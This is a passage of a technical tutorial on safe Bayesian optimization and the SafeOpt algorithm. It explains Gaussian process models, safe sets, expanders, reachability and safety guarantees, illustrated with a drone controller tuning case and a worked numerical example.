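# Safe Bayesian optimization with Gaussian processes: the SafeOpt method, its assumptions and its tutorials

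## What problem does safe Bayesian optimization solve?

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for finding good settings of a system by experiment when a bad setting can do damage during the search. It grew out of Bayesian optimization, a technique for experiments that are slow or expensive. Each trial updates a statistical model of the system, and the model determines which setting to try next, so that few trials are needed. In the safe variant, every setting tried, not only the final one, must also meet a safety requirement with high probability. The main line of work began with the SafeOpt algorithm, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

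The first such search on a robot tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small drone with four rotors (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*). The controller multiplies the drone's distance from its target by one number and its speed by another, then uses the sum as the desired pitch angle. These numbers are called gains. In each test flight, the target jumped by one metre and the drone received a score for five seconds of flight. Deviations from the target and hard manoeuvres lowered the score.

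Both gains could range from −0.6 to 0.1, which the researchers divided into 10,000 combinations. They knew one combination, (−0.4, −0.4), that kept the drone stable but flew it badly. Lowering the gains from there makes the drone unstable, and positive gains certainly crash it. The range therefore included both good settings and settings that would crash the drone. Nobody could calculate where the crashes began, because the on-board software that carries out the pitch command is proprietary and its delays were unknown, so the researchers could learn about a setting only by flying it.

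### The requirement

Sui and colleagues put the problem in general form. There is a finite set D of inputs and an unknown function f that gives each input a value. In round t the algorithm picks an input xₜ and receives a noisy measurement yₜ = f(xₜ) + noise. It should find an input with as high a value of f as possible, subject to

f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t,

where h is a safety threshold that the user fixes beforehand. For the drone, x is the pair of gains, f is the flight score and h is the lowest score that the engineers will accept. A floor under the score also tends to keep out instability, since an unstable drone scores very badly over five seconds. The threshold has to lie below the score of the starting gains: if the two were equal, the algorithm could never classify a neighbouring setting as safe. Sui and colleagues had other uses in mind as well, among them choosing electrical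 stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern hurts, and recommending films that the viewer will at least not hate.

In this formulation f measures both how good an input is and how safe it is, but a good input is not always safe. An aggressive controller, for example, can track its target closely on average and still overshoot, or demand more than the motors can deliver. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore gives safety its own unknown functions, each of which must stay at or above zero. One of its examples is the smallest distance between a robot and an obstacle over a whole run.

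The condition applies to f(xₜ), the value without noise, so a single low reading does not count as a violation if the underlying value is high enough. The tutorial and review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the condition to the noisy outcome of each run. This version is arguably more natural for a drone, because an individual flight can hit the wall even if the average flight would not.

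### Milder versions of the problem

Much of the literature that mentions constraints addresses an easier problem, constrained Bayesian optimization, which Stenger and colleagues define as requiring only the final answer to satisfy the constraints. The search may violate them along the way. Their example is a controller tuned to use little energy. Without a limit on its tracking error, the best solution would be to set every gain to zero, but exceeding that limit in a test only wastes the test. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) similarly distinguishes feasibility constraints from safety constraints, and an input can satisfy either kind while violating the other. A feasibility constraint decides whether a solution is of practical use, and violating it has no serious consequences, whereas violating a safety constraint means that equipment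 breaks or a person dies.

Between these two problems are cases in which failures are harmful but tolerable. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples: a child who learns to ride a bicycle by falling several times, and an industrial drill that may break a few bits during testing but learns to drill faster. The paper's algorithm receives a fixed number of permitted failures and takes more or less risk depending on how many remain. The paper also points out that a search that allows no failures, and so only extends a known safe area, will miss a better safe area if unsafe ground separates the two. For the drill, missing better settings would be worse than breaking a few bits.

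A failure may also leave nothing to measure. If a four-legged robot falls over in the middle of a jump, there is no jump height to record. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) presents a model for experiments that return a number when they succeed and only the fact of the crash when they fail. The method also estimates the boundary between success and crash from the data, so the user does not have to supply a threshold. It has to observe some crashes to do this, so it is unsuitable where even one crash is unacceptable.

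Cautious Bayesian optimization is the variant most easily confused with safe Bayesian optimization. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske (2020), in *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search*, allow a new trial only where the model's uncertainty is below a chosen fraction of its value before any data were collected. This keeps the search near settings it has already tried, which lowers the risk of damage and lets the method work with more than a hundred parameters. The rule has no safety threshold, however, and the researchers describe cautiousness as related to safety but different from it.

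### Gaussian processes

All of these methods judge an input before trying it, so they need a model that predicts f and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The usual choice is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions in which the values of f at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. Users specify a GP by choosing a prior mean (the mean before any data), which most set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values of f at x and x′. The kernel affects how much a measurement at x reveals about f at x′.

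A common kernel is the squared exponential:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

The lengthscale ℓ is the distance over which the relation between the function's values at two inputs fades. The kernel equals 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at one lengthscale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three, where the two values are almost unrelated. The squared exponential kernel describes very smooth functions. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a kernel from the Matérn family, which allows rougher ones.

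Measurements turn this starting distribution, the prior, into a posterior. After t trials the posterior at any input x is again normal, with mean and variance

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σₙ² I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σₙ² I)⁻¹ kₜ(x).

Here yₜ is the list of measurements, kₜ(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each input tried so far, Kₜ is the table of kernel values among the tried inputs, σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, with more weight on those taken close to x. The variance starts at its prior level k(x, x) and shrinks by an amount that depends on how close the tried inputs are to x.

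A small example makes the formulas concrete. Let x be a single number between 0 and 1, with lengthscale 0.2, noise variance 0.01 and threshold h = 0. One trial at x = 0.3 has returned y = 1. With a single measurement the matrix to invert is just the number 1 + 0.01, and the formulas shrink to

μ₁(x) = k(x, 0.3) / 1.01 and σ₁²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0.3)² / 1.01.

At x = 0.35 the kernel value is exp(−0.05² / 0.08) = 0.969. The posterior mean is therefore 0.96, and the variance is 1 − 0.939/1.01 = 0.070, so the standard deviation is 0.26. At x = 0.40 the kernel value is 0.882, the mean is 0.87 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Doubling the distance from the trial lowers the mean by only 0.09 but nearly doubles the standard deviation.

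The measured value y appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance, so a rule that only avoids uncertain inputs cannot replace a safety requirement. For example, a rule that admits every input whose standard deviation is at most half its prior level would admit 0.40, even if the trial at 0.3 had returned −1.

### Why GP-UCB tries unsafe inputs

The standard way to choose the next trial from such a model is GP-UCB, short for Gaussian process upper confidence bound. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed it and gave it its guarantee. The rule takes the input with the highest optimistic estimate:

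xₜ = the x in D that maximizes μₜ₋₁(x) + β σₜ₋₁(x).

The confidence multiplier β sets how many standard deviations GP-UCB adds to the predicted mean (Srinivas and colleagues, like Sui and colleagues, write it as the square root of their β). The sum is a compromise between always trying the input with the highest predicted mean, which tends to get stuck on a local peak, and always trying the most uncertain input, which wastes trials on regions where the maximum cannot be. GP-UCB can therefore choose an input either because its predicted mean is high or because its value is very uncertain.

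In the example, with β = 2, the model gives these figures after the one trial at 0.3:

| Input x | Mean | Standard deviation | Optimistic estimate | Probability that f(x) < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.19 | negligible |
| 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 1.49 | 0.01% |
| 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 1.83 | 3% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.23 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 50% |

The optimistic estimate is highest at about 0.55 and, by symmetry around the trial at 0.3, equally high at 0.05. GP-UCB therefore tries one of these inputs next, although the model gives each a nearly one-in-three chance of being unsafe. The rule even ranks 0.90, where the model has almost no information, above 0.40. It favours uncertain inputs, but uncertainty is what makes an untried input dangerous, and the rule does not include the safety threshold h. Lowering β does not solve the problem. At β = 0, the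 rule repeats the trial at 0.3, where the mean is highest, and this gives no information about any better setting.

The same approach would have ended the drone experiment at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with the gains (0.1, 0.1), the corner of the square where the model was most uncertain, and that these gains make the controller unstable. Fröhlich and colleagues report that standard Bayesian optimization tends to over-explore the boundaries of the search region early on, which in robotics produces many poor runs and little information. Sui and colleagues saw a milder form of the same behaviour with film ratings. GP-UCB started from a film that one viewer had given the top mark, and its fourth recommendation fell below the threshold.

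All of this is consistent with the guarantee that Srinivas and colleagues proved. Their result concerns regret, the gap between the best possible value and the value obtained, and it implies that average regret shrinks towards zero as trials accumulate. The average can still shrink towards zero after any number of disastrous early trials, provided they become rare later. Such a guarantee is reasonable for sensor readings or advertisements, where a bad trial is merely a loss, but a drone that crashes on its first flight cannot make up for the crash in later trials.

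### What has to be assumed

Restricting the search to safe inputs requires knowing which inputs are safe before trying them. Data alone cannot establish this, because however many inputs have given good results, there is always some function that agrees with all of those results and falls below the safety threshold h at an input in between. Sui and colleagues call the problem without assumptions "clearly a hopeless task", for two separate reasons.

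The user must supply a seed set, a collection of inputs known to be safe before the search starts, because otherwise even the first trial could be unsafe. A single input is enough. For the drone it was the pair (−0.4, −0.4). Berkenkamp and colleagues note in their 2016 paper that in robotics, a safe but mediocre starting point often comes from a simulation or from experience with the machine. The seed set also limits what the search can achieve, because the best setting overall may not be reachable from it through safe steps.

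The other reason is that we cannot infer anything about the seed's neighbours from the seed without assuming that f does not change too abruptly. SafeOpt makes two such assumptions.

The more intuitive one is a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast f can change per unit of distance. This means |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of inputs, where d is the distance between them. Suppose f(0.3) = 1 and L = 5. Then f cannot fall below zero within 0.2 of that input, so every input from 0.1 to 0.5 is safe without further trials. With L = 20, only inputs from 0.25 to 0.35 are guaranteed to be safe.

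The RKHS norm measures the complexity of a whole function relative to a kernel. Each kernel comes with its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), whose basic building blocks are copies of the kernel centred at different inputs. For a function made of finitely many such bumps, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the formula from which the norm follows:

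‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

With the kernel of the running example, one bump of height 1 has norm 1. The simplest function that passes through given values at 0.3 and 0.4 is the one with the smallest norm. If both values are 1, this function is the sum of two bumps with weights of 0.53, and its norm is 1.03. If the function falls from 1 to 0, its norm is 2.13. To fall from 1 to −1, it needs two large bumps of opposite sign that almost cancel, with weights of 8.5 and −8.5, and its norm rises to 4.13. Abrupt change over a distance shorter than the lengthscale requires a large norm. A user who knows that the norm of f is at most 2 and that f(0.3) = 1 can therefore exclude an unsafe value at 0.4.

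On a finite set of inputs, every function has a finite norm under a kernel such as the squared exponential, as Sui and colleagues note in a footnote. Assuming that the norm is finite therefore excludes no functions. To exclude any, the assumption must set a specific upper limit B on the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues consider B very difficult to derive from the kind of knowledge users have.

The lengthscale matters just as much. If it is changed in the example from 0.2 to 0.05, with the same measurement y = 1 at 0.3, the posterior mean at 0.40 drops from 0.87 to 0.13 and the standard deviation rises from 0.48 to 0.99, almost exactly its value before any trial. Only the user's belief about how far one result reaches has changed, not the system. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose 0.05 for each of the drone's gains because they considered a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain enough to make performance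 very different. They recommend erring towards short lengthscales when in doubt, although this requires more flights because each one reveals less about the settings around it.

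## How does SafeOpt choose what to try next?

SafeOpt uses the same Gaussian process as GP-UCB, but it uses a pessimistic estimate of f to decide which inputs it may try and an optimistic estimate to decide which of those are worth trying. In each round, it computes a confidence interval for f at every input and extends the set of inputs it has certified as safe. Among the certified inputs that could enlarge this set or turn out to be the best, it then tries the one with the widest confidence interval.

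The running example is enough to follow every step. SafeOpt needs a finite set D, so let the inputs be the 101 grid points 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The seed set contains only 0.3, the threshold is h = 0 and the confidence multiplier is 2. Let the true function, which the algorithm does not know, be

f(x) = 1.70 k(x, 0.3) − 1.71 k(x, 0.55) + 1.81 k(x, 0.8).

This function has two hills, one with a height of 1.16 at x = 0.22 and the other with a height of 1.26 at x = 0.88. Between them, f is negative from x = 0.49 to x = 0.60, so those inputs are unsafe. The RKHS norm of f is just under 2, so B = 2 is a valid norm bound.

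### Confidence intervals

In round t, the model gives each input the interval

Qₜ(x) = [μₜ₋₁(x) − β σₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + β σₜ₋₁(x)].

After the first trial at 0.3 returns 1, the interval there runs from 0.79 to 1.19. At 0.37 it runs from 0.23 to 1.64, and at 0.55 from −1.33 to 2.23. The theory prescribes a multiplier β that depends on the norm bound, the noise and the information gain, but Stenger and colleagues report that most applications fix it at 2 or 3.

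SafeOpt does not use Qₜ directly. It intersects each new interval with all earlier ones:

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x).

Cₜ(x) runs from the lower bound ℓₜ(x) to the upper bound uₜ(x). The lower bound can therefore only rise over time, and the upper bound can only fall.

Without the intersection, an unlucky measurement could shrink the safe set. Suppose a second trial at 0.3 returns 0.8. The model's interval there narrows but also moves down, to between 0.75 and 1.04. Its lower bound drops from 0.79 to 0.75, and inputs that SafeOpt had certified using the higher bound could lose their certification. The intersection keeps the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds, which gives 0.79 to 1.04. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) gives the same reason for this step, explaining that SafeOpt requires a safe set that never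 shrinks, even if a later interval is wider than an earlier one. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that the convergence proof needs this property, but they drop the intersection in their practical version.

Intersecting the confidence intervals makes errors permanent. If noise once pushes a lower bound above the true value, no later measurement can lower that bound. The failure probability δ has to include this case.

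The intervals also need starting values. Before any data, the model's interval for f(0.3) is [−2, 2], so the seed would not count as safe and the search could not begin. SafeOpt therefore starts with C₀(x) = [h, ∞) for every seed, because the user already knows that f is at least h there. For every other input, it starts with the whole real line.

### The safe set

A trial at one input can certify others because f cannot fall faster than the Lipschitz constant L allows. The safe set in round t is

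Sₜ = {x′ in D : ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in Sₜ₋₁}.

Under the formula, x′ passes the test if the lowest plausible value at an already certified input, minus the largest possible drop between that input and x′, still meets the threshold. If there are several constraints, x′ must pass this test for each one.

With the squared exponential kernel, the norm bound gives a value for L, because the values of f at two inputs differ by at most B · √(2 − 2k(x, x′)), which is at most B · |x − x′| / ℓ. In the example, B = 2 and the lengthscale ℓ is 0.2, so L is 10. The lower bound of 0.79 at x = 0.3 then certifies every input within 0.079 as safe, which on the grid means the inputs from 0.23 to 0.37. SafeOpt may now choose among these 15 inputs, whereas GP-UCB would have chosen 0.55 or 0.05.

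The grid must be fine enough for this to work. With a spacing of 0.1, the nearest neighbours of 0.3 would lie outside the certified distance of 0.079, so the first trial would certify no new points.

Both the safety and the speed of the search depend on L. With L = 2, the same trial would have certified every input from 0 to 0.69, including the unsafe ones between 0.49 and 0.60. If L is too large, the search is safe but slow. The steepest slope of f in the example is about 6.5, and with L set to that value, the first trial would have certified inputs within 0.12 instead of 0.079. Even a perfectly chosen L reflects only the function's steepest slope. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), which proposes a competing method, objects that a constraint may be flat in one direction and steep in another, yet SafeOpt has to expand as though both were steep.

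### Expanders and potential maximizers

Not every certified input deserves a trial. SafeOpt considers only two kinds. An expander is a safe input whose measurement could lead to new certificates:

Gₜ = {x in Sₜ : uₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in D outside Sₜ}.

This is the test for the safe set with the upper bound in place of the lower one. An input x passes if it could certify a new input when f(x) is as high as is plausible under the model. At 0.3 the upper bound is 1.19, so 0.3 is an expander if an uncertified input lies within 0.119. The uncertified inputs 0.22 and 0.38 are 0.08 away, so 0.3 qualifies.

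More measurements at 0.3 could certify only inputs between 0.079 and 0.119 away from it. The lower bound already certifies everything closer, and nothing farther can be certified from 0.3 even in the best case. Repeated trials bring the lower and upper bounds together until no uncertified input lies between the two distances, and 0.3 stops being an expander. An input near the edge of the valley with an upper bound of 0.05 is not an expander, because certifying a neighbour one grid step away requires a value of at least 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Without the expander test, SafeOpt could keep measuring the edge of the safe set long after that edge had stopped moving.

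A potential maximizer is a safe input that could still be the best one:

Mₜ = {x in Sₜ : uₜ(x) ≥ the largest ℓₜ(x′) among all x′ in Sₜ}.

If one input's value is at least 0.96, another whose value is at most 0.79 cannot be the best, so SafeOpt does not measure it as a candidate for the best input. The set Mₜ is never empty because it always contains the input with the highest lower bound.

Each set makes up for a weakness of the other. A search that used only expanders would enlarge the safe set as far as possible and then stop without having determined which certified input is best. If it used only potential maximizers, it would still expand wherever the edge of the safe set might contain the maximum, but it would not cross an area of low values to reach a better one behind it.

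From the two sets together, SafeOpt picks the input with the widest interval:

xₜ = the x in Gₜ ∪ Mₜ that maximizes wₜ(x) = uₜ(x) − ℓₜ(x).

Berkenkamp and colleagues reject the simpler rule of trying the most uncertain input in the whole safe set. They consider it wasteful because the search would learn the entire function, including areas already certified as safe that are clearly mediocre and have no uncertified neighbours.

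### The whole algorithm

Put together, the steps look like this:

```
Given: grid D, kernel, noise variance, multiplier β,
       Lipschitz constant L, seed set S, threshold h, accuracy ε

lower(x) = h for every seed, minus infinity elsewhere
upper(x) = plus infinity everywhere

repeat
  S = all x' in D with lower(x) - L*d(x,x') >= h for some x in S
  G = all x in S with upper(x) - L*d(x,x') >= h for some x' outside S
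  M = all x in S with upper(x) >= highest lower bound in S
  x = the input in G or M with the largest upper(x) - lower(x)
  if upper(x) - lower(x) <= ε:
      return the input in S with the highest lower bound
  try x, record the measurement, update the Gaussian process
  for every input z in D:
      lower(z) = max(lower(z), mean(z) - β*sd(z))
      upper(z) = min(upper(z), mean(z) + β*sd(z))
```

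The first four rounds of the example show how the procedure works. To keep the numbers simple, suppose each measurement happens to equal the true value.

| Round | Certified inputs | Next trial | Interval there before the trial | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 to ∞ | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.23 to 1.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.17 to 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.25 to 1.99 | 1.11 |
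| 4 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.27 to 1.47 | 0.82 |

In round 2, the inputs 0.23 and 0.37 are equally uncertain, and the table shows the case where the algorithm picks 0.37. After the first round, every trial falls on an edge of the safe set, where the model's uncertainty is greatest. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe this as typical and regard it as an advantage. The trials that expand the safe set also give a rough picture of all of it, so the algorithm can rule out many potential maximizers before examining them closely.

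The safe set grows faster on the left, where values are high and each new certificate covers inputs further away. On the right, f falls towards the valley, so the lower bounds are small and the edge advances by only one grid step in the last round shown. In general, Gₜ and Mₜ can only shrink while the safe set stays the same, because the intervals never widen. Both can grow again when new inputs join the safe set.

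The search stops when the widest interval in Gₜ ∪ Mₜ is no wider than ε. Sui and colleagues note that the algorithm uses ε only in this stopping rule, so the user can also let it run until the budget for trials is spent. A smaller ε requires more trials. With the example's noise, shrinking the interval at one input to a width of 0.1 takes about 16 trials if only that input is tried, although in practice trials at neighbouring inputs also narrow the interval.

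SafeOpt returns the input with the highest lower bound among those it has certified as safe. It uses the lower bound rather than the mean because one lucky measurement can give an input a high mean, whereas a high lower bound means that the value is good even under a pessimistic reading of the data.

Later algorithms have largely kept this structure. According to Kim and colleagues, the methods that SafeOpt inspired share the steps of building the safe set and then deriving expanders and maximizers from it. Their survey includes one version that expands the safe set and optimizes in two separate stages, and another that searches with swarms of candidate inputs.

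### Why the most promising safe input is the wrong choice

There is an obvious shortcut. GP-UCB is unsafe only because it chooses from all of D, so one could keep its rule and restrict the choice to certified inputs:

xₜ = the x in Sₜ that maximizes μₜ₋₁(x) + β σₜ₋₁(x).

Sui and colleagues call this heuristic SAFE-UCB and compare SafeOpt with it in their experiments. It is as safe as SafeOpt because it certifies inputs in the same way, but it doesn't use expanders or maximizers.

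In the example, SAFE-UCB would make the same four trials as SafeOpt. At the start, the inputs on the edge of the safe set are both the most uncertain and the most promising, so the two rules agree. They differ at the valley. In round 4, the certified input 0.42 has an interval from 0.03 to 0.79, while the lower bound at 0.20 is already 0.96. SAFE-UCB picks the input with the highest upper bound, so it chooses 0.20 or one of its neighbours over 0.42. More trials near 0.20 reveal almost nothing about 0.42, so with a fixed multiplier SAFE-UCB never tries it. SafeOpt also rules out 0.42 as the maximum, but 0.42 is still an expander, so SafeOpt tries it once its interval is the widest one left.

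Here the difference doesn't hurt SAFE-UCB, because the valley is unsafe and neither rule can cross it. If the valley's lowest value were 0.3 instead of below zero, SafeOpt could certify inputs across it as safe, a few grid steps at a time, and find the higher hill on the other side. SAFE-UCB would stay on the left hill. In some runs of Sui and colleagues' simulations, SAFE-UCB never expanded from boundary inputs whose values were only slightly above the threshold, and it got stuck at a local optimum.

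SafeOpt uses extra trials because it expands in every direction where it can still certify more inputs as safe. *Transductive Active Learning* criticizes it for doing so even in directions already known to be poor. The paper also notes that the test for expanders looks only one step ahead, so it ignores any large area that measuring an input would open up two steps later. A more targeted search would save trials wherever nothing valuable lies beyond a region of low values. But skipping such a region without some reason to believe that nothing valuable lies beyond it risks missing a better input, and the upper bounds at 0.42 and its certified neighbours don't indicate how high the hill at 0.88 is.

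### The best value within reach

How good can the final answer be? The natural standard would be the global maximum of f, but SafeOpt cannot always reach it, and Sui and colleagues argue that no safe algorithm could. They therefore define which inputs a safe search can hope to certify. If an algorithm knows f to within ε at every input in a set S, the one-step reachability operator gives the inputs that it can certify from there:

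R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x in D : f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}.

This rule is the same as the one for the safe set, except that f(x′) − ε replaces the lower bound. The margin ε is needed because measurements are noisy, so a finite number of trials can determine f only approximately.

The newly certified inputs can certify further ones in turn. Applying the operator again and again until nothing new appears gives its closure, R̄_ε(S₀), which is the reachable set. The target for SafeOpt is the best value in this set:

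f*_ε = the maximum of f(x) over all x in R̄_ε(S₀).

In the example with ε = 0.1, the first step from the seed reaches inputs up to about 0.09 away. Repeated steps cover everything from 0 to 0.45, then stop. The value at 0.45 is 0.17, and subtracting ε leaves 0.07, less than the 0.1 needed for one more grid step. The inputs 0.46, 0.47 and 0.48 are safe, but these steps cannot reach them. The target is therefore 1.16, the top of the left hill, and not 1.26. To find the higher hill from this seed, an algorithm would have to try an input that it could not certify.

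A smaller ε does not help much, since the reachable set ends at 0.47 even with ε = 0. *Transductive Active Learning* explains why certificates based on a Lipschitz constant L can never cross an unsafe region if L is correct. If the value at x is high enough to certify x′, it is also high enough to certify every input on the straight line between them, so x cannot certify x′ if any input on that line is unsafe. In the example, the seed therefore determines which of the two hills the search can find.

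An algorithm that learns f only up to ε and generalizes through the Lipschitz constant alone cannot certify an input outside the reachable set. Sui and colleagues claim this for every algorithm that learns f only up to ε, but a kernel contains more information about f than the Lipschitz constant does, and an algorithm that uses it can have a larger reachable set. For this reason, *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) defines reachability through the Gaussian process itself, without a Lipschitz constant.

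The difference can be large when the kernel encodes a strong pattern. *Transductive Active Learning* tested a function with three safe bumps, using a model whose kernel was built from a sine wave. Two were known to be safe at the start. After 100 trials, SafeOpt had not found the third, while the competing method had used the wave pattern to identify it as safe and had moved there. Such jumps are much harder with an ordinary squared exponential kernel, because measurements give little information about inputs several lengthscales away. The best reachable value is a fair target for SafeOpt, but it depends on how the algorithm certifies inputs as well as on the function and the seed.

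### Certifying inputs without a Lipschitz constant

The Gaussian process already supplies a lower bound at every input, including those that nobody has tried. An algorithm can therefore certify an input by its own lower bound:

Sₜ = S₀ ∪ {x in D : μₜ₋₁(x) − β σₜ₋₁(x) ≥ h}.

This rule doesn't need L. In the example, the first trial certifies inputs within about 0.09 of 0.3, or 0.21 to 0.39 on the grid. The Lipschitz rule certifies 0.23 to 0.37 after the same trial, but it would have certified the wider range if L had been below about 8.6.

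Sui and colleagues suggested this option in their original paper. They proposed certifying an input if it passes either test, and proved a version of their guarantee for the combination, with a worse limit on the number of trials. They also remarked that in practice one can rely on the confidence intervals alone by setting L to infinity, but then no input can pass the original test for expanders.

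For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced that test with one based on a hypothetical measurement. The new test takes a certified input x, assumes that a noise-free measurement there has returned its upper bound, and recomputes the model. If the lower bound of any uncertified input now reaches the threshold, x is an expander. After the first trial in the example, the interval at 0.39 runs from 0.02 to 1.77. A measurement of 1.77 would suggest a steep climb, and the recomputed model would certify everything up to about 0.62, including the unsafe valley. This does no harm because SafeOpt then discards the hypothetical measurement and takes the result only as a sign that a real trial at 0.39 might be worthwhile.

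Recomputing the model for every certified input is slow. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid most of this work because SafeOpt needs only the most uncertain candidate. Their program first finds the widest interval among the potential maximizers. It then checks the remaining safe inputs with even wider intervals, starting with the widest, and stops at the first expander. It often has few or no inputs to check. Their Python package, also called SafeOpt, implements both this version and the original 2015 algorithm.

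Both ways of certifying an input rely on the confidence intervals containing f, which depends on the kernel, the norm bound and the noise level. The Lipschitz rule also depends on L, and if L is too small, it can certify an unsafe input even when every interval is correct. Certifying an input by its own lower bound avoids this error, but a user who knows from physics how fast f can change then has no way to give the algorithm that knowledge as a possible safeguard.

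Researchers disagree about whether to use the Lipschitz bound L. Berkenkamp and colleagues consider it unnecessary and another possible source of error, because the kernel already expresses how smooth the function is and is easier to choose. Fiedler and colleagues reply that a known Lipschitz bound is additional knowledge that the algorithm should use. The example suggests that the value of using L depends on where it comes from. An L calculated from the norm bound and the lengthscale adds no information to the model, and in the example it certifies a smaller area than the model alone. An L from an independent source can certify a larger area, and it can also be right when the kernel is wrong.

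Dropping L also weakens the theoretical guarantees. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that their version, which became popular in robotics, remains safe with the same probability, since every input it tries has a lower bound above the threshold or belongs to the seed set. They do not prove that it explores everything within reach, and they describe such a proof as difficult, so the method is not guaranteed to find the best reachable input.

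## What does the safety guarantee say, and why does it hold?

The version of SafeOpt that certifies inputs through the Lipschitz constant L comes with a proof that it stays safe and also gets close to the best reachable value. Sui and colleagues state this as Theorem 1 of their 2015 paper. The theorem assumes that L and the norm bound B are correct, that every seed is safe, and that the measurement noise averages zero and never exceeds a known limit. If the confidence multiplier β follows a formula given in the paper, then with probability at least 1 − δ both of these statements are true:

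f(xₜ) ≥ h for every round t ≥ 1

f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every round t ≥ t*.

In words, every trial is safe, and after t* trials the value at x̂ₜ, the input SafeOpt would return, is at most ε below the best reachable value. In the running example, the best reachable value is 1.16 and ε = 0.1, so the returned input must have a value of at least 1.06. The ε bound applies only to the returned input, so SafeOpt may still be measuring mediocre inputs at the edge of the safe set after t* trials.

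The failure probability δ applies to the whole run, not to each trial. With δ = 0.05, the probability that a run includes any unsafe trials is at most 5%, however long the run is. The theorem does not limit how many unsafe trials a failed run contains, or how bad they are.

### What determines t*

The number t* is the smallest t that satisfies

t / (βₜ² γₜ) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε².

(Sui and colleagues write β for what is β² here, and their B limits the squared norm.)

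On the right-hand side, |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of inputs that an algorithm could certify as safe, step by step, if it learned f exactly. In the example, there are 48 such inputs, the grid points from 0 to 0.47. The constant C₁ = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σₙ²) depends only on the model's noise variance and is 1.73 here. Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side.

On the left, γₜ is the information gain, the most that t trials can reveal about f under the Gaussian process model. Trials at a set of inputs A yield the information

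½ ln det(I + K_A / σₙ²),

where K_A is the table of kernel values among those inputs and det is its determinant after the scaling and the addition of I. The information gain γₜ is the largest value of this expression over all choices of t inputs. In the example, one trial yields 2.31. A second trial at the same input adds only 0.34, while a second trial several lengthscales away adds another 2.31.

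As trials fill up the search range, each new one falls closer to an old one, so γₜ grows more and more slowly. Srinivas and colleagues proved that with the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions it grows no faster than (ln t)^(d+1). For the rougher Matérn kernels, their limit is a power of t with an exponent below 1. Finding γₜ exactly is computationally hard, but a simple procedure that always adds the most uncertain input obtains at least 63% of it. The posterior variance does not depend on the measured values, so a user can run this procedure and calculate an upper limit on γₜ before the search begins.

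### Why every certified input is safe

Suppose for now that the interval Cₜ(x) contains f(x) at every input and in every round. The seeds are safe by assumption. Take any other input x′ that SafeOpt certifies in round t. According to the rule for the safe set, some input x in Sₜ₋₁ satisfies ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. Therefore

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, the next holds because the interval at x contains f(x), and the last is the test that x′ passed. By induction, the safe set contains only safe inputs in every round. Since SafeOpt only tries inputs from this set, every trial is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the same induction for several constraints, which requires the intervals of all the constraint functions to be valid at the same time.

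This argument covers any method of choosing among certified inputs, including SAFE-UCB, because it doesn't use expanders or potential maximizers. It does assume that the value at each seed is at least h. If a seed's value is below h, its starting lower bound is wrong, and any certificate based on that bound may be wrong too.

If the intervals are valid, the proof is even shorter for the rule that certifies an input by its own lower bound: f(x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x′) ≥ h. For both rules, almost all of the difficulty is in choosing β so that the intervals are all valid with probability 1 − δ.

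### Why the search finds the best reachable value

The convergence argument starts from the same assumption and shows that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty among the expanders and potential maximizers must fall.

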